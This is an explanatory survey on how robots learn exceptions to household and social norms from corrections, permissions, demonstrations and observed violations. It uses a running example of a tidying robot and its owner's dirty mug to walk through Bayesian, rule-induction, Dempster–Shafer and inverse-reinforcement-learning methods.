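# Learning norm exceptions from corrections, demonstrations and observed violations

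## What is a norm exception, and why is it hard to learn?

A norm exception is a situation in which an act that a rule normally forbids becomes permissible, while the rule otherwise remains in force. People handle exceptions all day, mostly without noticing, but a household robot has to learn them, usually from a few remarks or from watching others. Researchers have approached this problem with Bayesian statistics, rule induction (programs that build general rules from examples) and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's values from their behavior.

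Take a robot that tidies a shared flat and has learned the rule "do not move Mira's things". One evening it stops at Mira's desk in front of a dirty mug, and Mira tells it to go ahead and take the mug to the sink. At least four readings of her permission fit:

- the robot may move this mug, and nothing else of hers
- it may move her dirty dishes
- it may move her kitchenware, dirty or clean
- it may move all her things, so the rule is gone

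The robot carries the mug away that evening, whichever she meant. The readings lead to different actions only the next morning, when a dirty plate, a clean teapot and a sketchbook are on the same desk.

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for robots that learn unstated local requirements, uses the term *reach* for the later situations to which a piece of feedback should apply. For example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person says "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. Once someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the laptop rule allows the old spot, but the edge rule still forbids it. The robot will repeat its mistake in a new scene if it interprets the correction too narrowly, and will refuse acceptable places if it interprets it too broadly.

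### Norms, contexts and exceptions

A *norm* is a shared rule that forbids, requires or permits an action in certain situations. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) calls a rule shared when enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, while putting milk in coffee is only a preference, even though many people do it. The definition does not require punishment, so a rule that everyone keeps without a single reprimand can still be a norm.

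The *context* is the features of a situation that a norm may depend on. Malle and colleagues list the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. For a tidying robot, the context also includes the object and its condition. Norms depend heavily on context. When the same researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene.

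A norm's *activation condition* is the set of contexts in which it applies. For Mira's rule, that is any context in which the object belongs to Mira. An *exception*, or override condition, is a context inside the activation condition in which the norm gives way, for instance when Mira's object is also a dirty dish. Contexts outside the activation condition are not exceptions. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz point out in *Know your exceptions* that a dog is no exception to "birds fly", because nobody expected the generalisation to cover dogs. *OLED* (2026), a method for monitoring robots at work, gives each family of rules separate entries for when it applies, what would count as visible evidence of a violation, and which exceptions are legitimate. For a delivery task, an object put down at the wrong destination is evidence of a violation, while an object on its way to the right one is normal.

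### A rule with "unless" in it

The best-known worked example in this literature is a rule about opening curtains, which Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) developed for a robot that helps people dress in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They began with a simple rule that respects the user's autonomy, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user asks. But the user may be undressed, so they added an "unless" clause to protect the user's privacy, under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Because this refusal could badly upset the user, they added a second "unless" clause, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. In the version used by Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, the robot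 also warns the distressed user.

The middle part of this rule is itself a privacy norm, which forbids opening the curtains while the user is undressed. Being undressed is the norm's activation condition, and high distress is its exception. The same fact can therefore be an exception to one norm and the activation condition of another.

"Unless" is slipperier than it looks. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, take the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It commits the speaker to Ana's attending if she is not in Rome. It leaves open what happens if she is, since she might join remotely. Strictly, then, "do not move Mira's things unless they are dirty dishes" forbids moving her other things and is silent about the dishes. The phrase "in which case" fills the gap, and with it the curtain rule becomes three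 plain conditionals:

- asked, and the user is dressed: open the curtains
- asked, and the user is undressed but not highly distressed: keep them closed and say why
- asked, and the user is undressed and highly distressed: open them

Earlier formalisations treat "unless" as an inclusive "or". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) rejects that reading for chains of clauses, because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "(p or q) and (p or r)", and rewrites the rule with if, then and else. Under Casadei and colleagues' formal condition, a clause takes effect only if its own condition and those of all earlier clauses hold, and the next clause's condition does not. If the two "unless" clauses were swapped, the robot would refuse to open the curtains for an undressed user who is distressed, but open them for one who is calm. A learner that has found both exceptions can therefore still get the rule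 wrong by nesting them in the wrong order.

### Why an exception does not refute the rule

Mira's permission to move something does not prove the norm "do not move Mira's things" false, because the norm is not a claim about every case, the way "all triangles have three sides" is. If it were, the robot could discard it after one contrary case. Sacco and colleagues use two examples to distinguish exceptions from counterexamples. In the first, someone says that pupils can reach a school only by bus or train, but Bob arrives by car. Bob is a counterexample, so the generalisation is false. In the second, someone says that students have no salary, and Eve is a doctoral student with a bursary. She is an exception, and both statements are still true.

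Rules that tolerate exceptions are *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument defeasible when its premises give real support to a conclusion that could still be false, so that further information can defeat it. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Suppose a robot knows only that a mug is Mira's, so it should leave the mug alone. If it then learns that the mug is dirty, it may take it. If it also learns that a paintbrush is soaking in the mug, it should leave it after all. Each new fact overturns the previous verdict, even though that verdict was reasonable given the facts known at the time.

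A conclusion can be defeated in two ways. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason for the opposite conclusion, as when Mira wants her dirty dishes in the sink. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion, as when the robot infers from a name sticker that the mug is Mira's, then learns that she puts her stickers on everything in the flat. The robot needs a new exception in the first case and a better way of telling whose mug it is in the second.

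The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a designer could not write every exception into a rule, but that it would still be a rule. If someone promises to visit a friend but stays with a person they find dangerously ill, there was still a rule about keeping promises. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," Hart wrote. It is hard to say what should follow the "unless". A full list is impossible if the exceptions have no end, and "unless there is a reason not to" is empty. In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton proposes an alternative based on one rule *superseding* another. A rule does this when its conditions include all of the other's and something more, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. For example, "Mira's dirty dishes may go to the sink" supersedes "Mira's things stay where they are." Every rule then carries a tacit condition, which Holton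 labels "That's it", that no further true rule and set of facts supersedes it in the case at hand.

That condition is hard for a robot to meet because it concerns what is absent. Townsend and colleagues concede that their method cannot guarantee a complete set of defeaters. They stop adding clauses when further refinement no longer raises anyone's confidence in the rule.

### One event, five explanations

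Suppose the robot watches Jonas, Mira's flatmate, carry a mug from her desk to the kitchen. Mira looks up and goes back to her book.

| What was going on | How it could be so | Mira's next dirty mug |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Mira is content for dirty dishes to go to the sink | The robot may take it |
| Norm never active | The mug was Jonas's own | Leave it |
| Violation | Jonas had no leave, and Mira let it pass | Leave it |
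| Excused violation | Jonas honestly took the mug for his own | Leave it, and do not hold it against Jonas |
| Repealed norm | Mira announced last week that anyone may move her things | Take it, and the sketchbook too if need be |

All five cases look the same on camera. The excused violation is the easiest to mistake for an exception, because Mira reacts mildly to both. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, from an excuse, which denies that the person was responsible for it. An exception works like a justification, because it means that what Jonas did was all right and that others may do it too. An honest mistake excuses Jonas but doesn't give anyone permission to do the same.

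A repeal can also be mistaken for an exception because people do both. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) observe in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* that people add exceptions and also change their minds. Two common heuristics for settling conflicts between norms are to prefer the more specific one or the more recent one. "Take the mug" is both more specific and more recent than the norm it conflicts with, so it could be an exception or a repeal.

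### Weighing the readings

Bayes' rule is the standard way to move from several possible explanations to a judgement about which is likely. The learner starts with a *hypothesis space*, the candidate rules and exceptions it can consider, and gives each hypothesis H a prior probability P(H). After some evidence E, the *posterior* probability is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(E | H) is the chance of seeing that evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it at all, summed over the hypotheses.

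In this example, the robot starts with invented priors for the four readings of Mira's permission: 30% for this mug only, 40% for dirty dishes, 20% for kitchenware and 10% for everything. Her permission doesn't change these probabilities, because all four readings predict it equally well. A learner that also assumes she picked the mug as a typical example can favour the narrower readings, an idea known as the size principle. The next day the robot reaches for her clean teapot, and she says no. The robot allows a 5% chance that any single verdict is misleading, the noise level that Zhang and colleagues build into their rule learner.

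| Reading | Prior | Chance of a "no" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This mug only | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 42% |
| Dirty dishes | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 56% |
| Kitchenware | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 1% |
| All her things | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1% |

The products add up to 0.68, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. One refusal has made the two broad readings very unlikely. The odds of "this mug" against "dirty dishes" are still three to four, because the refusal was equally likely under both readings.

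The same arithmetic can revise beliefs about facts instead of rules. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, use it to work out who owns what. Suppose a robot's only rule is that it must not throw away owned things, and it gives a can a 30% chance of being owned. Someone then stops the robot from throwing the can away. If the can is owned, a ban is certain. The robot knows no other ground for a ban, so it had expected one with probability 0.3. The posterior probability that the can is owned is therefore 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. By the same reasoning, a robot whose hypothesis space contains no exceptions hears Mira permit the mug and concludes that it cannot be hers. Tan and colleagues let their robot record such a verdict separately, as a permission or ban for a particular object. It can record, for example, that it may handle everything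 of Blake's except a favourite pencil.

Learning from behaviour requires a different tool. A *reward* is a number that scores a situation or an act, and a *policy* assigns an act to each situation an agent may meet. Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from what a person did and looks for rewards under which those acts would have made sense. Suppose Jonas clears the table every evening, works around Mira's books and carries off her dirty plates. Perhaps moving her things carries a penalty, except when they are dirty dishes. Or perhaps the penalty applies to the plates too, but getting dirty dishes off the table matters more to him. The second account makes the rule a *soft constraint*, which other aims can outweigh, rather than a *hard constraint*, which they cannot. Both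 accounts explain every evening so far, but they predict different behaviour on an evening when Jonas is tired and clearing up matters less to him.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Corrections vary in how much information they give. Tan and colleagues imagine a robot that picks up a mug to take it to the sink and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this remark, the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it should not pick it up, and that the ownership is the reason. "Not there" conveys only the ban. A bare yes or no about one act also leaves open whether the alternatives would have been acceptable. Similarly, permission for one act doesn't establish how far that permission extends.

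Stating a rule helps, but people leave out conditions that are clear from the setting. Someone who shouts "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it". Tan and colleagues argue that speakers often mean something narrower than their words but rarely something broader. For example, hardly anyone says "my stuff" to mean everybody's. Their system therefore looks for extra conditions on a rule it has been given and does not widen the rule. Spoken norm instructions are rare in any case, according to Malle and colleagues.

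Demonstrations take less effort to collect, since Jonas clears the table anyway. They show what he did, but only indirectly what he was allowed to do. If he never touches the sketchbook, he may be respecting a ban or may have had no reason to move it. As an old friend, he may also be allowed to do things that a robot is not.

The remaining scenes are those in which someone seems to break the rule. If Mira snaps at Jonas, her *sanction* suggests a violation, but it could be for taking the mug or for interrupting her reading. If she stays silent, the act may have been permitted, or she may not have noticed or wanted a quarrel. Silence is weak evidence for an exception, since norms can survive with no sanctions at all.

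### What makes exceptions harder than rules

Exceptions are rare almost by definition, and a careful learner has reason to distrust rare events. The four readings above assumed that Mira meant what she said. A more suspicious robot might start with a 1% belief that her rule has any exception for dishes, and allow the same 5% chance that a verdict is misleading. Her "go ahead" is then 19 times more likely if the exception exists than if it doesn't, but the robot's belief in the exception still rises only to 16%, so it would sooner believe it had misheard her. Assuming that fewer verdicts are misleading would fix this, but the robot would then learn a new exception every time she misspoke.

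Stated reasons are even rarer. Mira knows why she made an exception for the mug, but she has no need to explain because both of them can see that it's dirty. Yet the reason determines what else the exception covers. "It's dirty" would extend it to the plate, and "I've finished with it" might extend it to the newspaper as well.

Whether a robot should act also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the scoring that Zhang and colleagues use, an acceptable act earns 1 point, an unacceptable one loses 1, and not acting scores 0, so a robot should act whenever it thinks permission is more likely than not. After the teapot, the readings that allow moving a dirty plate add up to 58%, so the robot should take the plate to the sink. But if Mira's grandmother painted the plate and moving it wrongly loses 9 points, the robot needs to be more than 90% sure, so at 58% it should not move the plate.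 The robot could also ask a question, which loses half a point in the same scheme. With the painted plate, asking would on average score slightly better than doing nothing (0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08). With an everyday plate, the robot would do better to act without asking, for an average of 0.16.

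## What can a robot learn from being corrected or given permission?

When Mira lets the robot take her mug, the robot can remember that it may move this mug, and it can also change its rule about her things. The ownership learner that Tan and colleagues ran on a Baxter robot in 2019 does both. Later systems have replaced most of its parts, but Tan and colleagues published their learning procedures almost line by line, so readers can follow how a single permission changes a rule.

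### Rules and remembered verdicts

The learner's rules are all prohibitions, and the robot may do anything they don't forbid. A typical rule is `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, which bans throwing away anything that belongs to somebody. Rules of this form are called Horn clauses, in which one or more conditions must all hold for a single conclusion to follow. The conditions concern things the robot can perceive or has heard about, such as an object's colour, its place in the workspace or its owner.

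Since the robot is rarely certain who owns what, a rule can apply to a degree. Suppose Alexis is the only person the robot keeps track of, and it is 75% sure that a wallet is hers. The ban on throwing the wallet away then has a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the ban if that strength is above a threshold the user has set.

Verdicts on particular objects, such as "allow picking up this mug", go into a database beside the rules. Tan and colleagues call them object-specific permissions. The robot can also use each entry as an example for learning a more general rule. An entry contains an action and an object but no context, so it can't record why Mira said yes or when her permission runs out. A robot relying on the entry alone would take the mug again next week, even if it is full of fresh tea.

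### Adding and subtracting conditions

To see how the procedures work on Mira's mug, suppose the robot can tell who owns an object and whether it is dirty, is kitchenware, and is on Mira's desk. The robot already has permission to pick up Jonas's clean plate from the table and his newspaper from Mira's desk. Then Mira stops it from picking up her sketchbook, which is also on the desk.

A new ban triggers a procedure called `coverExample`. It starts from a rule with no conditions, which would forbid picking up anything. It then adds conditions to find a rule that still covers the sketchbook but covers as few permitted objects as possible. "On the desk" would also cover the newspaper, and "clean" would also cover the plate. "Mira's" covers neither, so the robot adopts the rule "do not pick up Mira's things". If even the best candidate covered too many permitted objects, the robot would add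 no rule.

When the robot is given permission, it runs `uncoverExample`. For each rule that forbids the newly permitted act, it looks for a narrower version that covers the permitted object and as few forbidden ones as possible, then subtracts that version from the rule. For the mug, "Mira's dirty things" and "Mira's kitchenware" score the same, because the only forbidden object so far, the sketchbook, is neither dirty nor kitchenware. If the robot picks kitchenware, its rule becomes "do not pick up Mira's things unless they are kitchenware".

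The next morning the robot reaches for the clean teapot, and Mira says no. No rule covers the teapot any more, so `coverExample` runs again. The shortest rule that forbids picking up the teapot but doesn't forbid anything permitted is "do not pick up Mira's clean things".

| Mira's verdict | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|
| No to the sketchbook | Nothing of Mira's |
| Yes to the dirty mug | Nothing of Mira's that isn't kitchenware |
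| No to the clean teapot | Nothing of Mira's that isn't kitchenware, and nothing of Mira's that is clean |

Together, the last two rules forbid everything of Mira's except her dirty kitchenware. The robot has found the right exception without having an entry for "dirty dishes", because neither ban covers them.

The robot was also lucky. If it had picked "dirty" on the first evening, its rule would have become "do not pick up Mira's clean things". That rule forbids picking up the teapot, so the robot would have left the teapot alone and Mira would have had nothing to correct. Its rule would still let it carry off her paint-stained apron.

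### When Mira states the rule herself

People can also give the learner a rule directly. Speakers tend to leave out conditions, so the learner checks the rule against past verdicts before adopting it. If Mira says "don't touch my stuff" after giving permission for the mug, the procedure `coverRule` looks for an extra condition that exempts the mug.

A stated permission goes through the same check. Suppose Mira says "you can take my kitchenware" the day after refusing the teapot. The procedure `uncoverRule` narrows her permission to "dirty kitchenware", so that it covers as few forbidden objects as possible, and subtracts only that from the ban. This is sensible if she had forgotten about the teapot, but if she has changed her mind, her earlier refusal still overrides her explicit permission.

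### Is the rule wrong, or the owner?

When a verdict contradicts the rules, the robot may have a bad rule or be wrong about who owns the object. Tan and colleagues wanted to weigh both possibilities with Bayes' rule, but they had no principled way to give every possible rule a prior probability, so they used a cutoff. If more than 10% of people's verdicts conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

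That revision depends on what other rules the robot knows. In the earlier example of the can with a 30% chance of having an owner, the ban proved that the can had an owner because the robot knew no other reason for a ban. Suppose the robot also knows a rule about dirty things, which has an independent 50% chance of forbidding the act. It then expects a ban with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. After a ban, the chance that the can has an owner rises only to 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%.

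The starting figure comes from a classifier that compares the can with objects whose owners the robot knows. It uses position, colour and when each person last touched the object. The rule learner uses only these starting figures, not the revised ones, because otherwise the robot would treat its own guesses as evidence.

The 10% cutoff makes an old rule much harder to amend than a new one. In the example above, the mug was the fourth verdict, so one conflict came to 25% and the robot changed its rule. If the robot had already collected 19 verdicts that fitted its rules, the mug would bring the conflicts to 1 in 20, or 5%, and the robot would sooner doubt that the mug was Mira's than change its rule. A second exception would make it 2 in 21, still just under 10%. Only the third, at 3 in 22, would start a search for a new rule. Until then, the robot could take that mug because of the stored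 verdict, but it would leave Mira's other dirty dishes on the desk.

### How well the learner did

Tan and colleagues tested the learner in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. Blocks with the same owner lay close together, and owners handled their blocks more often than other people did. The learner had to discover three rules from verdicts on individual blocks: throw away nothing that has an owner, pick up nothing that belongs to person 2, and collect nothing red. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right verdict, averaged over 100 trials. In the last column, the robot was only 40% to 80% sure of each owner.

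| Share of blocks with a verdict | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed it could do anything would have been right 58.3% of the time. The figure for the middle condition is 75% in the paper's text but 50% in its results table. The table is probably right, since the discussion also refers to "at least 50%".

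When the robot had verdicts on only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy overstated how well it had learned. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a learner misses real bans or predicts ones that don't exist, was 0.52 even with known owners. Tan and colleagues read the learned rules and found that they meant roughly the same as the true ones if the robot knew the owners and had verdicts on at least half the blocks. With less information, the rules often meant something quite different, even where they gave the right answers.

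In a second test, the robot had to throw away or collect every block it was allowed to, and received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes in each task. Without any rules, it would have made 15 when throwing blocks away, one for each owned block, and 8.75 on average when collecting them. Learning prevented more than half the mistakes in throwing blocks away but only about a quarter in collecting them.

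The experiment shows that the learner can find simple bans from a few verdicts, and that subtraction helps it narrow rules that are too broad. But none of the three rules had an exception, so the experiment didn't test how often the learner would recover one like Mira's dirty dishes.

In the second test, the robot also treated silence as approval, recording its own prediction as a confirmed example whenever it heard no correction. That was safe because the simulated teacher caught every mistake, but Mira might be out of the room when the robot makes one. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work on learning from corrections relied on assumptions about how to interpret people's feedback. They examine how a robot's competence and the readability of its movements affect the corrections people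 give.

A physical Baxter robot was clearing a table when a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot took this as a claim of ownership, a ban on throwing away that object and a general rule. It finished clearing the table without touching the other red objects, which it correctly guessed were also the user's. When a second person asked it to throw away one of the first user's objects, it refused and apologised. But when the second person claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away, so people could get an exception by lying about ownership.

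### What later ownership systems kept

Tan and colleagues' robot learned norms only for its own actions and had no concept of borrowing. Much of the later work infers who owns an object but does not learn rules. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) still score each possible owner of an object separately and correct the scores from users' answers. They argue that earlier methods, including Tan and colleagues', could mistake a borrower for the owner because they relied on cues such as who used an object last. Their system gives a language model each person's role and occupation and a history of who used the object and how. It asks a question only when several owners remain plausible. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects.

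*COOL* (2026), a system tested on a physical robot in an office, infers who owns objects from long observation, without conversation. Both systems are meant to help a robot find the right person's cup. Whether the robot may then wash the cup is a separate question, although a review of the field in *EgoAsk* (2026) lists ownership among the limits on what a robot may do with people's belongings.

Many robots can now read their rules as text. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, the model controlling the robot receives the house rules in its instructions. The instructions also tell it to check its memory when a request concerns someone's things, because the rules don't include everything the robot knows. The researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes to test whether models followed them or fell back on common custom. In 56 of 57 cases where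 a model had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones. A current model would probably follow Mira's exception if she wrote it down, but the older problem remains when she only says "go ahead". Like Tan and colleagues' robot, *CRAFT* handles this by combining remembered cases with explicit candidate rules, but it weights each by how well it has predicted people's feedback.

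### Telling ignorance from disagreement

A single probability may not show why a robot is unsure. If the robot puts the chance that it may move Mira's dirty dishes at 50%, she may have said yes half the time, or nobody may ever have asked her. Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning from incomplete evidence, distinguishes these cases with two numbers. The lower number, *belief*, measures the evidence for a claim, and the upper number, *plausibility*, is 1 minus the evidence against it. They form an interval whose width measures ignorance. The interval is [0, 1] when there is no evidence and close to [0.5, 0.5] when there is plenty of evidence that is evenly split.

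Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, attached such an interval to each norm, for example "in a library, reading is permissible". Their algorithm updates the interval after each piece of evidence d about a norm N by taking a weighted average of the old value and the new:

$$\text{Bel}_{\text{new}}(N) = p_1\,\text{Bel}_{\text{old}}(N) + p_2\,\text{Bel}(N \mid d)$$

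Plausibility follows the same formula. Suppose the old value gets a weight of 0.8 and the new evidence 0.2, and a clear yes counts as [1, 1] and a clear no as [0, 0]. Mira then gives three verdicts on whether the robot may move her dirty dishes:

| Verdict | Interval | Width | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 1 | 0.50 |
| Yes | [0.20, 1] | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Yes | [0.36, 1] | 0.64 | 0.68 |
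| No | [0.29, 0.80] | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The robot began ignorant, but it has now heard Mira say both yes and no. After the third verdict, the midpoint is almost back where it started, but the interval is only half as wide, because each verdict narrows it by a fifth whether Mira says yes or no.

Sarathy and colleagues tried the algorithm on judgements from 30 people about which actions are permissible in a library and on a jogging path. They used four of the actions, including running, in both places. The intervals narrowed towards the share of people who had said yes, and the algorithm learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. However, each norm in this test had only one context label. An exception needs at least one more condition than its rule, such as "when a phone rings" added to "in a library".

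Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, used the same algorithm with extra conditions and found that more specific norms had wider uncertainty intervals. They wanted a robot to learn what people mean by polite requests such as "Will you get me some noodles?" Using all 74 responses, the algorithm gave an interval of [0.88, 0.96] for the reading that the speaker wants someone to fetch noodles. When they added the condition that the listener is not a waiter, only about half the responses applied, and the interval widened to [0.73, 0.97]. With two conditions, about 18 responses were left. A robot that learns exceptions this way will usually be less sure of them than of its rules, because it has seen fewer cases.

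### The Pepper robot asks permission

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used these intervals on a real robot. They drove a Pepper, a humanoid robot, through ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each stop, Pepper guessed what kind of place it was in, and an experimenter typed in the correct answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes/no questions, chosen at random, about whether it was allowed to do things like walk around, listen or talk loudly. They set the limit to avoid annoying people, and three questions took about ten seconds. Pepper correctly identified four of the five places whose kind it had seen before, and recognised four of the other five as new.

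A single answer made Pepper certain, since a yes set the interval to [1, 1] and a no set it to [0, 0]. In the first library, the experimenter said that Pepper was not allowed to talk quietly. In the second, the answer was yes, and the interval became [0, 0.5].

This is almost the reverse of how the theory should work. A single answer should leave a robot largely ignorant, but Pepper's interval had no width after the first answer. The second answer added information but widened the interval. Pepper also had no way to learn that the two libraries might differ for a reason. Perhaps one had a group study area where quiet talk was fine. That exception would be worth learning, but Pepper stored both answers under "library" and became less certain about libraries in general. If it had a single entry for "things on Mira's desk", it would combine her no to the sketchbook and her yes to the mug in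 the same way.

Ayub and Wagner left having Pepper choose its actions by these norms to future work, so their study shows that a robot can collect permissions quickly, but not that it can use them to behave well. In the same year, Wen and colleagues noted that they knew of no system that updated such intervals as people corrected it, though the mathematics for doing so already existed.

### Instructing and evaluating

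People teach norms both by saying yes or no and by telling the learner what to do, and they switch between the two. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, proposed a "norm learning game" to make use of this. A simulated robot announces what it plans to do, and people correct the plan before anything goes wrong. This lets people teach bans, which are hard to learn by watching because people who respect a ban don't perform the banned action.

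The proposal distinguishes corrections by what they fix. "No, we aren't in the patient's room" corrects the robot's reading of the context. "Here, you also have to ask the doctor" adds a missing norm, and "it's more important to announce yourself first" changes how strongly a norm applies. The proposal treats exceptions as more specific contexts. A nursing robot may start with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room, then learn to answer if the patient asks it something. For Mira's robot, "yes, because it's dirty" would be a correction of this kind, and far more useful than "yes" alone.

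In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting, either by instructing it or by evaluating the actions it proposed. Most of them (89.5%) used both methods, and their choices depended on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had been learning. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that growing trust in the robot affects these choices. A learner that accepts only one kind of feedback therefore misses some of the teaching people offer. It could also misread a switch in method, for instance if a teacher stops giving instructions because the robot is doing well.

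Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built an algorithm that learns from both. The robot estimates a reward for each kind of place it can enter and works out a policy from these rewards. The policy gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in situation s. When a teacher names the right action, the robot adjusts its rewards, written w, to make that action more probable. When a teacher instead scores the robot's own action with a number f, the robot adjusts the rewards to reduce

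$$-f \log \pi(a \mid s; w)$$

A positive score makes the robot more likely to repeat the action, and a negative score makes it less likely to. When f = 1, the formula is the same as for an instruction, so telling the robot to do something has the same effect as praising it for having done it.

Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 cells, where the robot had to reach a goal and stay off cells of forbidden colours. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

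The results depended more on what the teacher evaluated. Some simulated teachers judged the robot's whole current way of behaving by its long-term results. Under these teachers, farsighted robots reached the goal but broke many norms, while shortsighted ones kept the norms but rarely reached the goal. Teachers who judged only the latest step, and penalised any violation at once, kept violations low with both kinds of robot. The robot always treated feedback as a judgement of its last action, so it learned best from teachers who were judging that action.

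In a follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), the robot learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of guiding it through them step by step. But in the original grid, a forbidden colour was always forbidden. A robot with one reward per colour can't represent an exception, just as a robot with a single penalty for moving Mira's things couldn't make an exception for her dirty mug. To do that, it would need a separate feature for dirty dishes, which someone would have to supply or the robot would have to find.

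Other researchers have used explicit permissions and obligations alongside rewards. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state. The agent must then take the obligatory actions, so it has much less to learn by trial and error.

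## How are override conditions inferred from demonstrations?

A robot can learn a rule from what people avoid. If nobody takes a short route, something is probably keeping them off it, and that may be a rule. In *constraint inference*, a learner that already knows roughly what a person is trying to achieve computes which prohibitions would explain why they don't do it in the most direct way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as inferring the constraints that experts adhere to. Exceptions are hard to fit into this definition because someone who uses one seems not to adhere to the rule.

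### Why an unused short cut suggests a rule

Suppose the flat has a second rule, "stay out of Mira's bedroom", which the robot doesn't know yet. It watches Jonas carry laundry to the balcony. He can walk through the bedroom (4 steps), along the corridor (5 steps) or through the living room (6 steps). The robot assumes he wants to save steps, so it gives each route R a reward of minus its length.

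The *maximum-entropy* model makes a route likelier the higher its reward, but still gives worse routes some chance. If ξ is a route, or more generally any sequence of situations and actions, its probability is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible routes. Each step saved makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Jonas should therefore take the bedroom on 67% of trips, the corridor on 24% and the living room on 9%.

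A constraint C removes some routes. For a set D of N independent demonstrations, the probability becomes

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the route obeys C and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(C) counts only the routes that obey C. Suppose Jonas stays out of the bedroom on ten trips. A bedroom ban leaves the numerator unchanged but cuts Z to a third of its value, so each trip becomes three times as likely, and all ten together more than 50,000 times as likely.

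Scobee and Sastry (2019) built an algorithm on this principle in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It looks for the constraint that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. If the algorithm could ban any combination of places and actions, the best constraint would always ban everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore let it ban only one place, action or feature at a time, and stop it when another ban would barely improve the fit.

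Their preferred stopping threshold was a drop of 0.1 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted behaviour is from observed behaviour. A ban that no demonstration breaks meets this threshold if it rules out at least 9.5% of the behaviour the model currently predicts. Once the bedroom is banned, the model predicts that Jonas will use the living room on 27% of trips. If he always takes the corridor, the algorithm will therefore ban the living room as well, even after a single trip. Further trips help only if he eventually walks through the living room.

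In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found the constraints that made a difference to the agent's behavior. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever do that anyway. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells it covered and wrongly marked three clear ones.

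### One trip through the bedroom

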